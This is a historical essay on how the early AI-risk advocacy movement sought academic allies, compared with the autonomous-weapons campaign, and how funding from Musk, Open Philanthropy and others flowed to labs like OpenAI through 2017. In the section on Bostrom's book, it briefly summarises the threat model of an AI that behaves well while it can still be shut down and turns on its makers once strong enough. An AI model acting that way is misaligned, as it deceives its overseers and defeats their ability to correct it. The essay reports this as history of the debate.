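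After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, other researchers could no longer ignore the subject. Krueger remembers that almost everyone he talked to mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. One of his supervisors, Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in deep learning, thought people were worried because they had read too much science fiction. He also argued that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. But he engaged with the question, writing 11 of the 66 replies in an email discussion Krueger had started, and he later became a prominent advocate himself.

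Krueger's account is one participant's memory, mostly of a single laboratory, and he has campaigned on the subject ever since. It also includes his opening email from that discussion, which is more hopeful than his recollections. In the email, he told his colleagues that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field".

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook, was much harder to dismiss as an outsider. Krueger first dated Russell's public statements to within about a year of *Superintelligence*, but later corrected himself and pointed to a 2013 conference panel. In May 2014 Russell co-wrote an article for the *Independent* with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. Müller and Bostrom quote them as writing that success in creating AI could be the last event in human history unless people learned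 to avoid the risks.

According to Krueger, his colleagues in deep learning dismissed Russell as a specialist in an older kind of AI. If that is right, the Singularity Institute's lack of credentials can't fully explain why researchers rejected its claim, since some of them also discounted a professor who had written the textbook.

### Ridicule, careers and grants

People who say that academia was not interested in AI risk may mean that academics ridiculed the idea, that working on it damaged careers, or that nobody would fund the work. There is good evidence of ridicule. Dreyfus refused to answer a questionnaire, Horvitz compared the enthusiasts' ideas to religion, and Krueger's colleagues thought he was crazy. But many researchers were unaware of the argument or had never considered it, and advocates could reach them more easily than those who held it in contempt.

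Damage to careers is harder to establish. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field and that researchers "feared for their careers" if they discussed it. He did not name anyone who had lost a job. He argued openly with his supervisor and later became a professor, though people the taboo drove away would not be there to describe it. One supporter of the advocates expected Chalmers's paper to help junior academics who were interested in the subject but felt they lacked permission to publish on it. The fear was probably real, and it fell mainly on people without secure jobs, unlike Chalmers, Horvitz and Russell, who had little to lose.

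The evidence on grants is the weakest. Horvitz and Selman recommended research but announced no money for it. There is no record of a computer science funder receiving a proposal on AI risk in these years, let alone rejecting one. A reviewer who did not take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously might still have approved a project on verifying the behaviour of autonomous systems, particularly after August 2009, when the applicant could cite AAAI's panel. Such a project would have been useful to the advocates. Horvitz later linked progress in verification, theorem proving and decision theory to the fear of losing control of intelligent machines, and the Singularity Institute was interested in some of the same mathematics.

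The advocates would still have needed a computer scientist to lead the project. A proposal on verification could have left out extinction, and an applicant afraid of ridicule would have been tempted to do so. But the panel's recommendations did not require that omission. The panel had discussed the loss of control openly, and some members wanted to study the most extreme version of it.

### Why no established researcher founded the field

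Respected academics had known about the idea for decades. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on or near machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that, of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought it negligible and most of the others thought it substantial. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Unlike the Singularity Institute, both men had university posts and colleagues willing to discuss the danger, so either could have tried to start a research programme on it.

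Most researchers probably held back because they thought the danger was very remote. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI, the organisers asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 per cent chose more than 50 years and 41 per cent chose never. Simulating every aspect is a demanding standard, but people who gave either answer had little reason to abandon promising work for a problem that might never arise. Selman says that many AI researchers changed their opinion within five years of the panel, mainly because machines were beginning to see and recognise things. Better arguments from the advocates might not have changed opinion much sooner.

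AI researchers also had an interest in reassuring people. In 2014 Horvitz worried that premature fears about losing control of AI might slow or shut down research that could benefit humanity. He expected that delays in bringing AI into healthcare and transport would continue to do more harm than the applications people feared. He may have been right, but anyone who holds this view will naturally put more effort into calming the public than into investigating the fear. Richard Smalley had taken a similar position on nanotechnology.

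Neither reason made it impossible for an established researcher to found the field. Horvitz is the best evidence. He had the prestige to assemble the panel in 2008, and when he looked for a university to host a permanent programme in 2014, he found one within months. He could probably have asked in 2009 if he had thought the matter urgent. A small programme at that point might have supported a few researchers working on verification and one or two on the intelligence explosion, with senior computer scientists to protect them from some of the ridicule.

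The advocates couldn't make Horvitz consider the risk urgent, so it was not their choice to go without an established founder. But after July 2009 they could easily have learned that McAllester, who had led the panel's work on loss of control, expected machines to outthink humans. They could have asked him to supervise a student or put his name to a joint proposal, which would have taken almost no effort and would not have required softening their claim. He might have refused, but there is no sign that anyone asked.

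A field that grew out of the panel would have had a broader agenda than the Singularity Institute's. Besides the loss of control, the members considered privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal responsibility for the mistakes of autonomous systems. Horvitz's list for Stanford added democracy, employment and warfare. AI ethics researchers later worked on many of these subjects. But neither the panel's interim report nor Horvitz's list mentions discrimination, and Horvitz, who led the panel, worked for Microsoft. Researchers who distrusted the technology industry would have had some of the same objections to this field.

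## A public campaign: autonomous weapons, 2009–2014

In September 2009, a month after Horvitz's panel published its interim report, four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) at a meeting in Sheffield. They were the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the bioethicist Robert Sparrow and the philosopher Peter Asaro. They feared that armies would deploy autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Less than five years later, 87 countries took part in talks on the subject in Geneva. The early AI risk advocates had been warning about a different danger for longer, but no human rights group or government was campaigning alongside them. ICRAC's history helps show whether they could have found such allies.

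### From Sheffield to Geneva

The American armed forces had included autonomous weapons in their plans since the early 2000s. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recall in *Armed military robots* that governments had held no international discussion of the ethical problems, so ICRAC called on them in its founding statement to start one urgently. It suggested that governments consider banning armed autonomous machines, robot weapons in space and nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles.

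*New Scientist* reported the founding in an article that ICRAC quotes on its website. The Register (2010), a British technology news site, was less respectful. It wrote that "nobody serious" had paid attention to Sharkey's fears and introduced Sparrow as an expert on the right to male pregnancy. ICRAC's founders held university posts but still faced ridicule, as the early AI risk advocates did.

Campaigners who had already won disarmament treaties then approached ICRAC. One was Richard Moyes, who had helped to achieve the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, and who discussed ICRAC's concerns with other charities. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch asked ICRAC how robot weapons related to the laws of war. That October the two groups met Moyes's organisation Article 36, the peace group IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences in New York,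 and they decided to campaign for a treaty. Pugwash, the scientists' movement that Cyrus Eaton had first paid for, had been warning about nuclear war for half a century before it took up this danger from AI.

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report calling on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons in advance. It wrote the report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, according to the school's *IHRC report outlines concerns about killer robots*. Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that the machines would lack the human qualities that help to restrain soldiers from killing civilians. It also argued that holding anyone responsible for the harm the weapons did would be hard, which would weaken the law as a deterrent. Three days after the report came out, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on developing such weapons. Officials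 had presumably been drafting it for months, but Altmann and his colleagues date serious discussion among governments from this point.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched at the British Parliament in April 2013. The next month Christof Heyns, the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, called on states to suspend at least the testing, production and use of autonomous weapons until they had agreed on a framework. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In November its 117 members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*.

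The talks took place over four days in May 2014. *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (Sharkey, 2014) lists five delegations that called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See. Many more, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, wanted people to keep meaningful control over attacks. The Czech Republic and Israel spoke of the weapons' advantages, but none of the 24 countries that discussed the next steps objected to continuing the talks.

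Twelve years later there is still no treaty. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an official of the organisation largely blames states that used the convention's consensus rule to block progress. She and other campaigners hoped that a conference in Geneva in November 2026 would give negotiators one year to write a binding agreement. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegates replaced the word "negotiate" with "develop" after some countries objected. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts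 now has two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding.

This record would discourage anyone who hoped to stop a dangerous technology quickly. But in 2009 the early advocates needed colleagues, money and a hearing, and were still a long way from needing a treaty. ICRAC got a hearing within five years.

### Who paid for it

The campaign achieved this with very little money of its own. The table combines the acknowledgements of Altmann and his colleagues with figures from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021).

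| Date | Source | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | German Foundation for Peace Research and Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, for ICRAC's workshop in Berlin | Not known |
| Financial year 2015 | Network for Social Change | $25,000 |
| Financial year 2017 | Oak Foundation | $25,000 |
| September 2018 | Austrian foreign ministry | €6,500 |
| April 2018 to March 2019 | Online donations from the public | Almost $1,000 |
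| 2019 | Whole budget, raised with the help of anonymous individual donors | About $1.2 million |

The earlier disarmament campaigns supplied most of what the new campaign would otherwise have had to buy. Until 2018 the campaign had no dedicated staff, and its coordinator, Mary Wareham, worked for Human Rights Watch. Mines Action Canada, a charity set up to fight landmines, managed its bank account. This help was probably worth far more than the early grants. A British research council also supported Sharkey as a senior media fellow from 2004 to 2010. The fellowship shows that a public funder would back a scientist who spoke to the press about robots and was openly worried about some of them, though it wasn't a grant for campaigning.

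The Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, received about $1.3 million in contributions in 2013, more than the campaign's entire budget in 2019. So a similar coalition could not have replaced the money from Thiel and Tallinn, at least in its early years. Governments that had paid charities to work on landmines gave the campaign nothing until 2018, and then only enough for a few plane tickets. When the campaign finally grew, it also relied on private donors, and nobody outside it knows where their fortunes came from.

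The campaign is much better evidence about allies than about funders. Human Rights Watch lent a staff member and its reputation to four academics who had a short statement and no budget. The early AI risk advocates had more money and had started earlier, but nothing suggests that they asked a similar organisation for help.

### How far the comparison carries

ICRAC had some advantages that the early AI risk advocates could not have copied. Armies were already using remotely piloted aircraft to kill people, and at the 2014 talks experts described existing weapons with various degrees of autonomy. The likely victims were civilians in war, whom Human Rights Watch already worked to protect. The laws of war also applied, and several countries mentioned the Martens Clause, a long-standing rule that weapons must respect the principles of humanity and the public conscience. The campaigners could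 therefore ask an existing treaty body to add to its rules. The early AI risk advocates were warning about extinction by a future machine, which had no victims yet and was not covered by any treaty.

These advantages explain why Human Rights Watch joined ICRAC, and why it might well have declined to work with the Singularity Institute. Human Rights Watch's lawyers would have struggled to identify a government to accuse or a law that an unfriendly superintelligence would break.

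Other differences were smaller. In 2013, Altmann and his colleagues described fully autonomous weapons as hypothetical, and *Losing Humanity* called for a ban on future weapons. Altmann and his colleagues also worried about being associated with science fiction and urged writers to take great care when borrowing from it. Within a year, Wareham was using science fiction to attract attention. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter 2016), a study based on interviews with campaigners, cites Wareham's article "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", which appeared just before the talks in Geneva.

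ICRAC also began without an agreed solution. In the special issue that Altmann and his colleagues edited, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen doubted that a complete ban would be practical, because it would be hard to define autonomy and check what a robot could do. They suggested that the American president first issue an order limiting American weapons. The founders published this disagreement and campaigned anyway, since at first they were only asking governments to talk. The early AI risk advocates could likewise have asked for a study or a meeting without knowing how to make a superintelligence safe.

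Approaching ICRAC would have taken little effort. Carl Shulman could have offered his 2009 paper on arms control to the 2010 workshop in Berlin, where an interdisciplinary group discussed arms control for robots. The organisers were struggling to be taken seriously themselves and might have refused it because a speaker on human extinction could have made this harder, but a refusal would have done Shulman no harm.

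The campaign is also relevant to the fear that drawing governments' attention to AI would lead them to turn it into a military project. ICRAC's members talked to governments in order to restrain their armies. The armies have kept developing autonomous weapons, but they had planned to do so before ICRAC existed. An advocate who asked only for limits would have given officials little new encouragement to build anything.

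### What the public thought

The campaign's polls came after its early successes. In January 2017 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 23 countries about the use of fully autonomous weapons. It found 56 per cent were opposed, 24 per cent were not and 19 per cent were unsure. In December 2018 it repeated the poll for the campaign in 26 countries, and 61 per cent were opposed. The two polls covered different sets of countries, so the rise may not reflect a change in opinion.

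People can also support a campaign in a poll without giving it money. In the financial year when 61 per cent of respondents took the campaign's side, the public gave it less than $1,000 online. The campaign had only recently redesigned its website to appeal to the public, and sympathetic people may have been giving to Human Rights Watch or Amnesty International, both members of the campaign. Still, early advocates who hoped to fund themselves through small donations could not have relied on public agreement alone.

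Before 2014, one experienced charity appears to have expected ordinary people to care about autonomous weapons. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch sent its supporters a petition about killer robots. According to Lawfare, a blog on national security law, Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch explained the petition's dramatic language by calling it a "fundraising appeal" meant to build grassroots support. A critic replied that the organisation wrote about the subject in the same way everywhere else. It is unclear how much the appeal raised, but a charity that depends on donations probably would not have sent it without expecting some response.

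People can object to a machine that shoots at civilians without believing that machines will ever be more intelligent than humans, so opposition to armed robots does not imply concern about extinction. It is unclear whether any pollster asked a representative sample about extinction from AI before 2014, and Michael Vassar's conversations with cab drivers cannot substitute for such a poll. Without one, neither the early advocates nor their critics could have known whether the public was interested, and the advocates' donors never required them to find out.

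### Why the advocates avoided mass appeals

The advocates were open to publicity, as the Singularity Summits show, but they rarely asked ordinary people to do anything beyond donate, such as join a group, protest or write to a politician.

This was partly because the institute expected to build a safe machine itself with a small team, and so had little need for public support. It kept to that plan after Dai appealed for more publicity in 2004.

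Most other explanations date from after November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, so hindsight may have influenced them. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, someone who runs an online guide to AI safety wrote that the community's thinkers "had very little faith in the wider info-sphere". He remembered that they had sometimes discouraged people from broad outreach. Another participant said that the community had been tiny, that most of its researchers had "no particular talent at talking to people", and that for 15 years the public had cared vastly more about the economy and health care.

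Many early advocates also expected an intelligence explosion so fast that voters and lawmakers would have no time to react. If they were right, persuading the public would achieve little. One participant thought this belief might have been one reason advocates neglected the public, but not the main one.

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer, adds that people in the field kept quiet for fear that attention would set off a race to build superintelligence. This is the best of the reasons, because it follows from the advocates' central claim. Later events partly support it, since Bostrom's 2014 bestseller helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But this fear should have made the early advocates most careful around investors and AI developers, who could start a race, and those were the people they talked to most. Yudkowsky, for example,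 introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, which was much more likely to produce a rival laboratory than a leaflet for churchgoers or trade unionists would have been.

### Elite-led and mass movements

Campos and Schiff think advocates limited their own choices by framing AI risk as a technical problem. People who worry about animals can eat less meat or join a protest, but if safety depends on advanced computer science, most people have no way to help. They also point out that a movement funded by a few rich people is vulnerable to whatever happens to those people, as AI safety supporters found after the 2022 scandal around the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. They think a broader base of donors might make the movement more resilient.

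They also describe what public pressure can achieve without much money. Henry Spira, an American animal rights campaigner, bought advertisements attacking companies such as Revlon and organised demonstrations against them, while talking regularly with their employees. The threat to the companies' reputations gave him leverage, and he kept up the pressure until they made the changes he wanted. Radical protesters can sometimes give moderates leverage too, by making them look more reasonable, but this can also backfire, and researchers disagree about how often it works.

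Campos and Schiff draw many of their lessons from movements that grew large and won at least some of their demands, so they may overestimate what a mass appeal would have done for AI risk. They accept that the field may have more in common with elite-led efforts, such as work on nuclear safety. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots fell between these two types. Academics and professional charities ran it with hardly any money from small donors, but they made their demands openly and had no ties to the companies that would build the weapons. The early advocates could have looked for partners like these without recruiting anyone from the public.

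### The protests of 2025 and 2026

Some advocates have recently tried to build the mass movement that their predecessors did not. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that in 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Holly Elmore, who directs the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, said in 2024 that her demonstrations were often very small because people who really understood the issue "tend to not like protesting".

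In March 2026 Trazzi organised a protest outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended, and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke. A month earlier he and Yudkowsky had met Senator Bernie Sanders, a prominent critic of billionaires. MIRI, which in 2001 wanted to persuade AI developers first, is now appealing to the public and politicians.

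By then capable AI was in daily use and many well-known scientists had warned that it could cause extinction. Yet Transformer reports that in a 2025 poll by Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance. If the subject drew only enough people to fill part of a street in 2026, a mass-membership group devoted to extinction risk would almost certainly have failed in 2008.

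The best objection is that movements take decades to build, and nobody had started building this one. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which began with a small committee in 1787 and won a ban in 1807. An organisation founded in 2005 might have been ready for the surge of interest after ChatGPT. But the abolitionists included former slaves who could describe what had happened to them, whereas early AI risk advocates would have had to keep volunteers together for 17 years with no existing machine to show as an example of the danger. They might have prepared a network and some proposals, but they probably could not have funded themselves through membership fees.

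Support for a wider cause is easier to find. In a recent British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 72 per cent of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that AI safety advocates will match the industry's political power only if they join forces with people worried about jobs, children and surveillance. Anton Leicht, a researcher and commentator, expects such an alliance to drop the issue of extinction and adopt more popular but less useful demands.

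Popular campaigns are also hard to control. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a young man who had reportedly posted messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer replies to such worries that decades of climate activism have not led to comparable violence against oil executives. Still, a small institute in 2009 could reasonably have decided not to take responsibility for thousands of strangers.

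Leicht's warning would also have applied to any coalition around 2010. ICRAC's founding statement covered peace, civilians and nuclear weapons, but not superintelligence. If the advocates had merged with the campaign, its lawyers would probably have asked them to keep quiet about extinction. But they could have taken part without merging. Pugwash joined while continuing its work on nuclear weapons, and one or two researchers from Oxford or the Singularity Institute could have joined while their institutes went on warning about AI risk. They would have gained regular contact with human rights groups and with academics such as Asaro and Sharkey. Campos and Schiff list autonomous weapons, algorithmic bias and job losses among the concerns from which the AI ethics movement grew.

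## Musk, Open Philanthropy and the AI laboratories, 2014–2017

In 2014 almost all research on AI risk took place at two institutes, MIRI in Berkeley and Bostrom's at Oxford, which together spent about $1.75 million on it. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes on the subject and spending had nearly quadrupled. These figures come from Sebastian Farquhar's guest post for AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which added up the budgets of groups trying to reduce the danger from superintelligence. The advocates had gained money and well-known supporters, so they could choose their allies more freely.

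Farquhar dates the growth to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. Bostrom restated the advocates' argument about machines with harmful goals, and warned that such a machine might behave well while its makers could still shut it down, then turn on them once it was strong enough. The advocates had made most of these points before, but mainly online and in specialist articles, which reached far fewer people than Bostrom's bestseller.

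By the summer of 2015, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had all warned publicly about AI. The book was only partly responsible for this, since Hawking and Stuart Russell had published their newspaper article before it came out. The book also attracted interest beyond the technology industry, and the Leverhulme and European grants to Cambridge and Oxford followed within two years. But Musk offered a large sum first. He had made his first fortune in internet companies and now ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX.

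### The conference in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute, whose five founders included Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI conference* (2015) states that the aim was to bring leading AI builders together with experts in economics, law and ethics. The organisers kept journalists out so that people would speak freely. According to a LessWrong post, *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, they also said nothing publicly about the conference until it was over, so an outsider could hardly have asked for a place.

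The programme, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), has biographies of 77 participants. Eleven worked for Google or its new subsidiary DeepMind, including Google's general counsel and DeepMind's three founders. Musk, Tallinn and two people from the venture capital firm Founders Fund also attended. So did many professors, including Russell; Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel; and Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Vassar represented the early advocates.

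The organisers had included people who neither built nor financed AI. James Moor had helped to found computer ethics in the 1980s. Heather Roff studied autonomous weapons, and Ryan Calo studied the law of drones, driverless cars and privacy. David Vladeck had spent more than 25 years with the public interest law firm Public Citizen before running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee had written a bestseller about the effects of digital technology on work.

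None of the biographies mentions research on fairness in machine learning, a young field that asks, for example, whether a program trained on past lending decisions will repeat the lenders' prejudices. Nobody represented a trade union or a civil rights group either. It is unclear whether the organisers invited such people and they declined, or whether nobody thought of them. Ethicists and lawyers were already attending, so the organisers could easily have added a few more guests, and Calo and Vladeck would probably have known whom to ask.

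### Where Musk's $10 million went

After the conference the institute published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the research heads of Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. On 15 January Musk announced that he would give $10 million for such research. He said he did so because leading AI researchers had called safety important. If that was his reason, he wanted the kind of professional endorsement that the Singularity Institute had been unable to show Karnofsky in 2011. But Musk already advised the Cambridge centre, so he probably needed little persuading.

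The centre's announcement, CSER (2015), says most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply, and nearly 300 did. In the summer the institute chose 37 projects to share about $7 million. Musk supplied about $6 million of this and Open Philanthropy $1,186,000. The other $4 million of Musk's gift was to go to whichever areas looked most promising.

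The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes the projects. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a policy research centre shared between Oxford and Cambridge, and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI was to study how to keep a superintelligent system's goals in line with human interests. Many other grants went to professors without ties to the early institutes. Dietterich wanted AI systems to recognise situations their designers had not foreseen and ask people for help. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University planned to make robots explain their decisions. Russell was to study how machines could learn what people want by watching them. Selman planned to use the mathematics of computation to estimate how quickly machines might advance beyond human intelligence, a question his panel had raised in 2009.

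Two grants went to people involved in the debate on autonomous weapons. Peter Asaro, one of ICRAC's founders, was to study who should be legally responsible when an autonomous machine causes harm. Roff was to work out what "meaningful human control" of weapons should require, and Richard Moyes's organisation Article 36 would pass her results to diplomats. That summer the institute also published an open letter in favour of banning offensive autonomous weapons, according to its newsletter (Future of Life Institute, 2015). So AI risk advocates and arms-control campaigners could work together without either side giving up its cause. However, the Future of Life Institute could offer its partners grants and famous signatures, which the Singularity Institute did not have in 2010.

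Other projects were close to the later concerns of AI ethics researchers. Michael Webb of Stanford was to study how to tax and support people in an economy where machines did most of the work. Moshe Vardi received $69,000 for a conference on AI and employment, and Michael Wooldridge planned a code of ethics for AI research. But few if any of the projects were about discrimination. The institute kept the rejected applications confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it turned down work on fairness or received no such proposals. It could have invited them by naming the subject in its call.

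Musk's money filled a gap. Francesca Rossi, a grant winner who led the main international AI conference organisation, said no other international programme offered the same mix of safety and different disciplines. Open Philanthropy called the Musk-funded programme the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Both had reasons to praise it, but Rossi knew the existing sources of research money well. Her remark suggests that academics who wanted to work on AI risk before 2015 would have struggled to find a suitable grant. Still, Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere.

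The programme's terms may have kept other academics away. The institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance and capped payments for university overheads at 15 per cent. Some strong applicants from leading universities withdrew between the first and second rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small sums and long forms were part of the cause, and that this was one reason the projects included so little on deep learning, the most active part of AI research.

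Open Philanthropy also worried that drawing attention to AI risk might lead to counterproductive regulation, although it expected the grants to make this less likely on balance. Someone like Vladeck, a former regulator, might have worried more about too little regulation. Such a disagreement would have made an alliance with consumer or civil rights groups harder, but the advocates could have asked for their help on particular projects, as they did with Roff.

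### Yearly spending and where it came from

Farquhar's count covers organisations and programmes that said they worked on AI safety or that people in the field identified as doing so. He left out general research on software reliability and work on near-term AI policy. For companies, he estimated how much time their researchers spent on safety and assumed a cost of $300,000 per person per year.

He did not work out how much of the money came from technology patrons, so the last column of the table is a rough estimate. It assumes that patrons supplied between half and nine-tenths of everything that companies did not fund themselves. The lower figure allows for insurance money at Oxford, foundation grants and MIRI's many small donors. The higher figure would be right if nearly all of MIRI's income came from people who made their money in technology, and if James Martin's endowment and a few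 similar donors paid for most of the work at Oxford.

| Year | Total spending | Companies' spending on their own researchers | Estimated share from technology patrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | None | 50–90% |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | $0.70 million | 40–70% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $1.60 million | 40–70% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $9.09 million | $2.10 million | 40–70% |

Farquhar also gives a total of $10.5 million for 2017, including an allowance for training in rational thinking. Technology companies and patrons with technology fortunes together paid for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the work in each year from 2015. Among the patrons, Thiel seems to have stopped giving in about 2015, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, and in 2017 MIRI received gifts from people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency.

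Most of the new money went to technical research, which made up more than 70 per cent of spending in 2016. Farquhar estimated spending on ethics at $190,000 and on outreach at $170,000. He said organisations were avoiding public messages that might frame the subject badly, but he thought someone should do more outreach. He also noticed that many people outside the AI safety community were moving into near-term AI policy. The Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had just announced a $27 million centre, about three times his forecast for the whole AI safety field in 2017, though its plans were still unclear to him. By then advocates could see that other funders were becoming interested in AI and society, and that they would not have to start every partnership themselves.

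### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that aimed to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. Its founders included Musk; Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who had also been in Puerto Rico; and Sam Altman, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. None of the early institutes decided to create it, but Musk and Sutskever had signed the open letter on safety months earlier, and they chose to respond to the danger by building advanced AI themselves. The Singularity Institute had planned in 2001 to do much the same.

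Musk could have put more money into academic research instead. His own programme had attracted more good proposals than his share of the money could cover, and expanding it would have cost far less than OpenAI, whose first backers promised up to $1 billion, a hundred times his gift to the Future of Life Institute. But a university laboratory would not have given him a leading position in AI, and the advocates probably could not have talked him out of wanting one.

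Many of them stayed on good terms with the new laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Altman and Dario Amodei, who had joined OpenAI, among the guests at its next large conference on AI. Farquhar also reports that several important researchers left MIRI, the Oxford institute and other organisations for DeepMind and OpenAI. They may have done more for safety at the laboratories than they could have outside, but their departures left fewer experienced people at organisations that could have criticised the laboratories independently.

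### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded by proposing a much closer partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

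Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that the charity wanted a close relationship with a company or laboratory that was trying to build transformative AI, had some of the best researchers and was advancing the science. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted this description. Such a partner could make safety research more respectable and improve career prospects for people who wanted to do it. Open Philanthropy also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It expected this influence to be worth more than anything OpenAI did with the money.

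Open Philanthropy had not always agreed with OpenAI about safety. When the laboratory began, its leaders stressed distributing AI broadly, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that some discoveries might have to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 the two organisations no longer clearly disagreed, and Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Some of the experts Open Philanthropy relied on to judge the field therefore worked for the laboratory it was about to fund, although these ties don't show that the decision was corrupt.

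Open Philanthropy could have funded only the safety research OpenAI had requested, or given more to academics. At the average size of the 2015 awards, $30 million would have paid for about 160 more projects, and Farquhar was warning that many of the existing grants would end in 2018 with nothing certain to replace them. In October 2017 the charity gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). That was an eighth of what OpenAI received. The yearly payment to OpenAI was larger than Farquhar's $9.09 million forecast for the whole field.

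Open Philanthropy had some good reasons not to divide the money among many small groups. It preferred not to provide too much of any one organisation's budget, and OpenAI had other large donors. It had also found fewer very strong proposals in the first round of applications for Musk's grants than the Future of Life Institute had led it to expect, so 160 more good projects might not have existed. But it could have built up a few university centres over several years, including some that studied the harms AI was already causing. By 2017 it was choosing among funding options, and a lack of other willing donors cannot explain its choice.

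The grant had critics at the time. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it exceeded all Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if OpenAI could have done without the money, it must have welcomed the grant for another reason, namely Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. Open Philanthropy barely discussed this drawback, since its published worries were mainly about whether the partnership would achieve enough.

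### Landau-Taylor's charge

Ben Landau-Taylor, who was part of the LessWrong community when these laboratories were starting, thinks the whole approach backfired. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that advocates told software entrepreneurs AI was the key to the future, and the entrepreneurs responded by building it. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became the company's first investor, and Tallinn was another important early investor. OpenAI's founders had learned from Yudkowsky how powerful AI might become, and the Puerto Rico conference encouraged them further. From 2015 the movement's leaders helped the laboratories recruit by inviting their heads to speak and look for staff at effective altruism conferences, and few of these leaders criticised the laboratories publicly until 2022.

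Landau-Taylor says this was predictable and that he predicted it. In 2013 he asked two leading advocates, one of them the head of MIRI, whether their warnings might inspire people to speed up AI research. He recalls that both called this entirely plausible and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh it. He is describing private conversations more than a decade later, so he may have forgotten some of their reasoning. But the advocates clearly understood the danger. Wei Dai had similar worries about the Singularity Institute's plans, and advocates avoided publicity partly because they feared starting a race.

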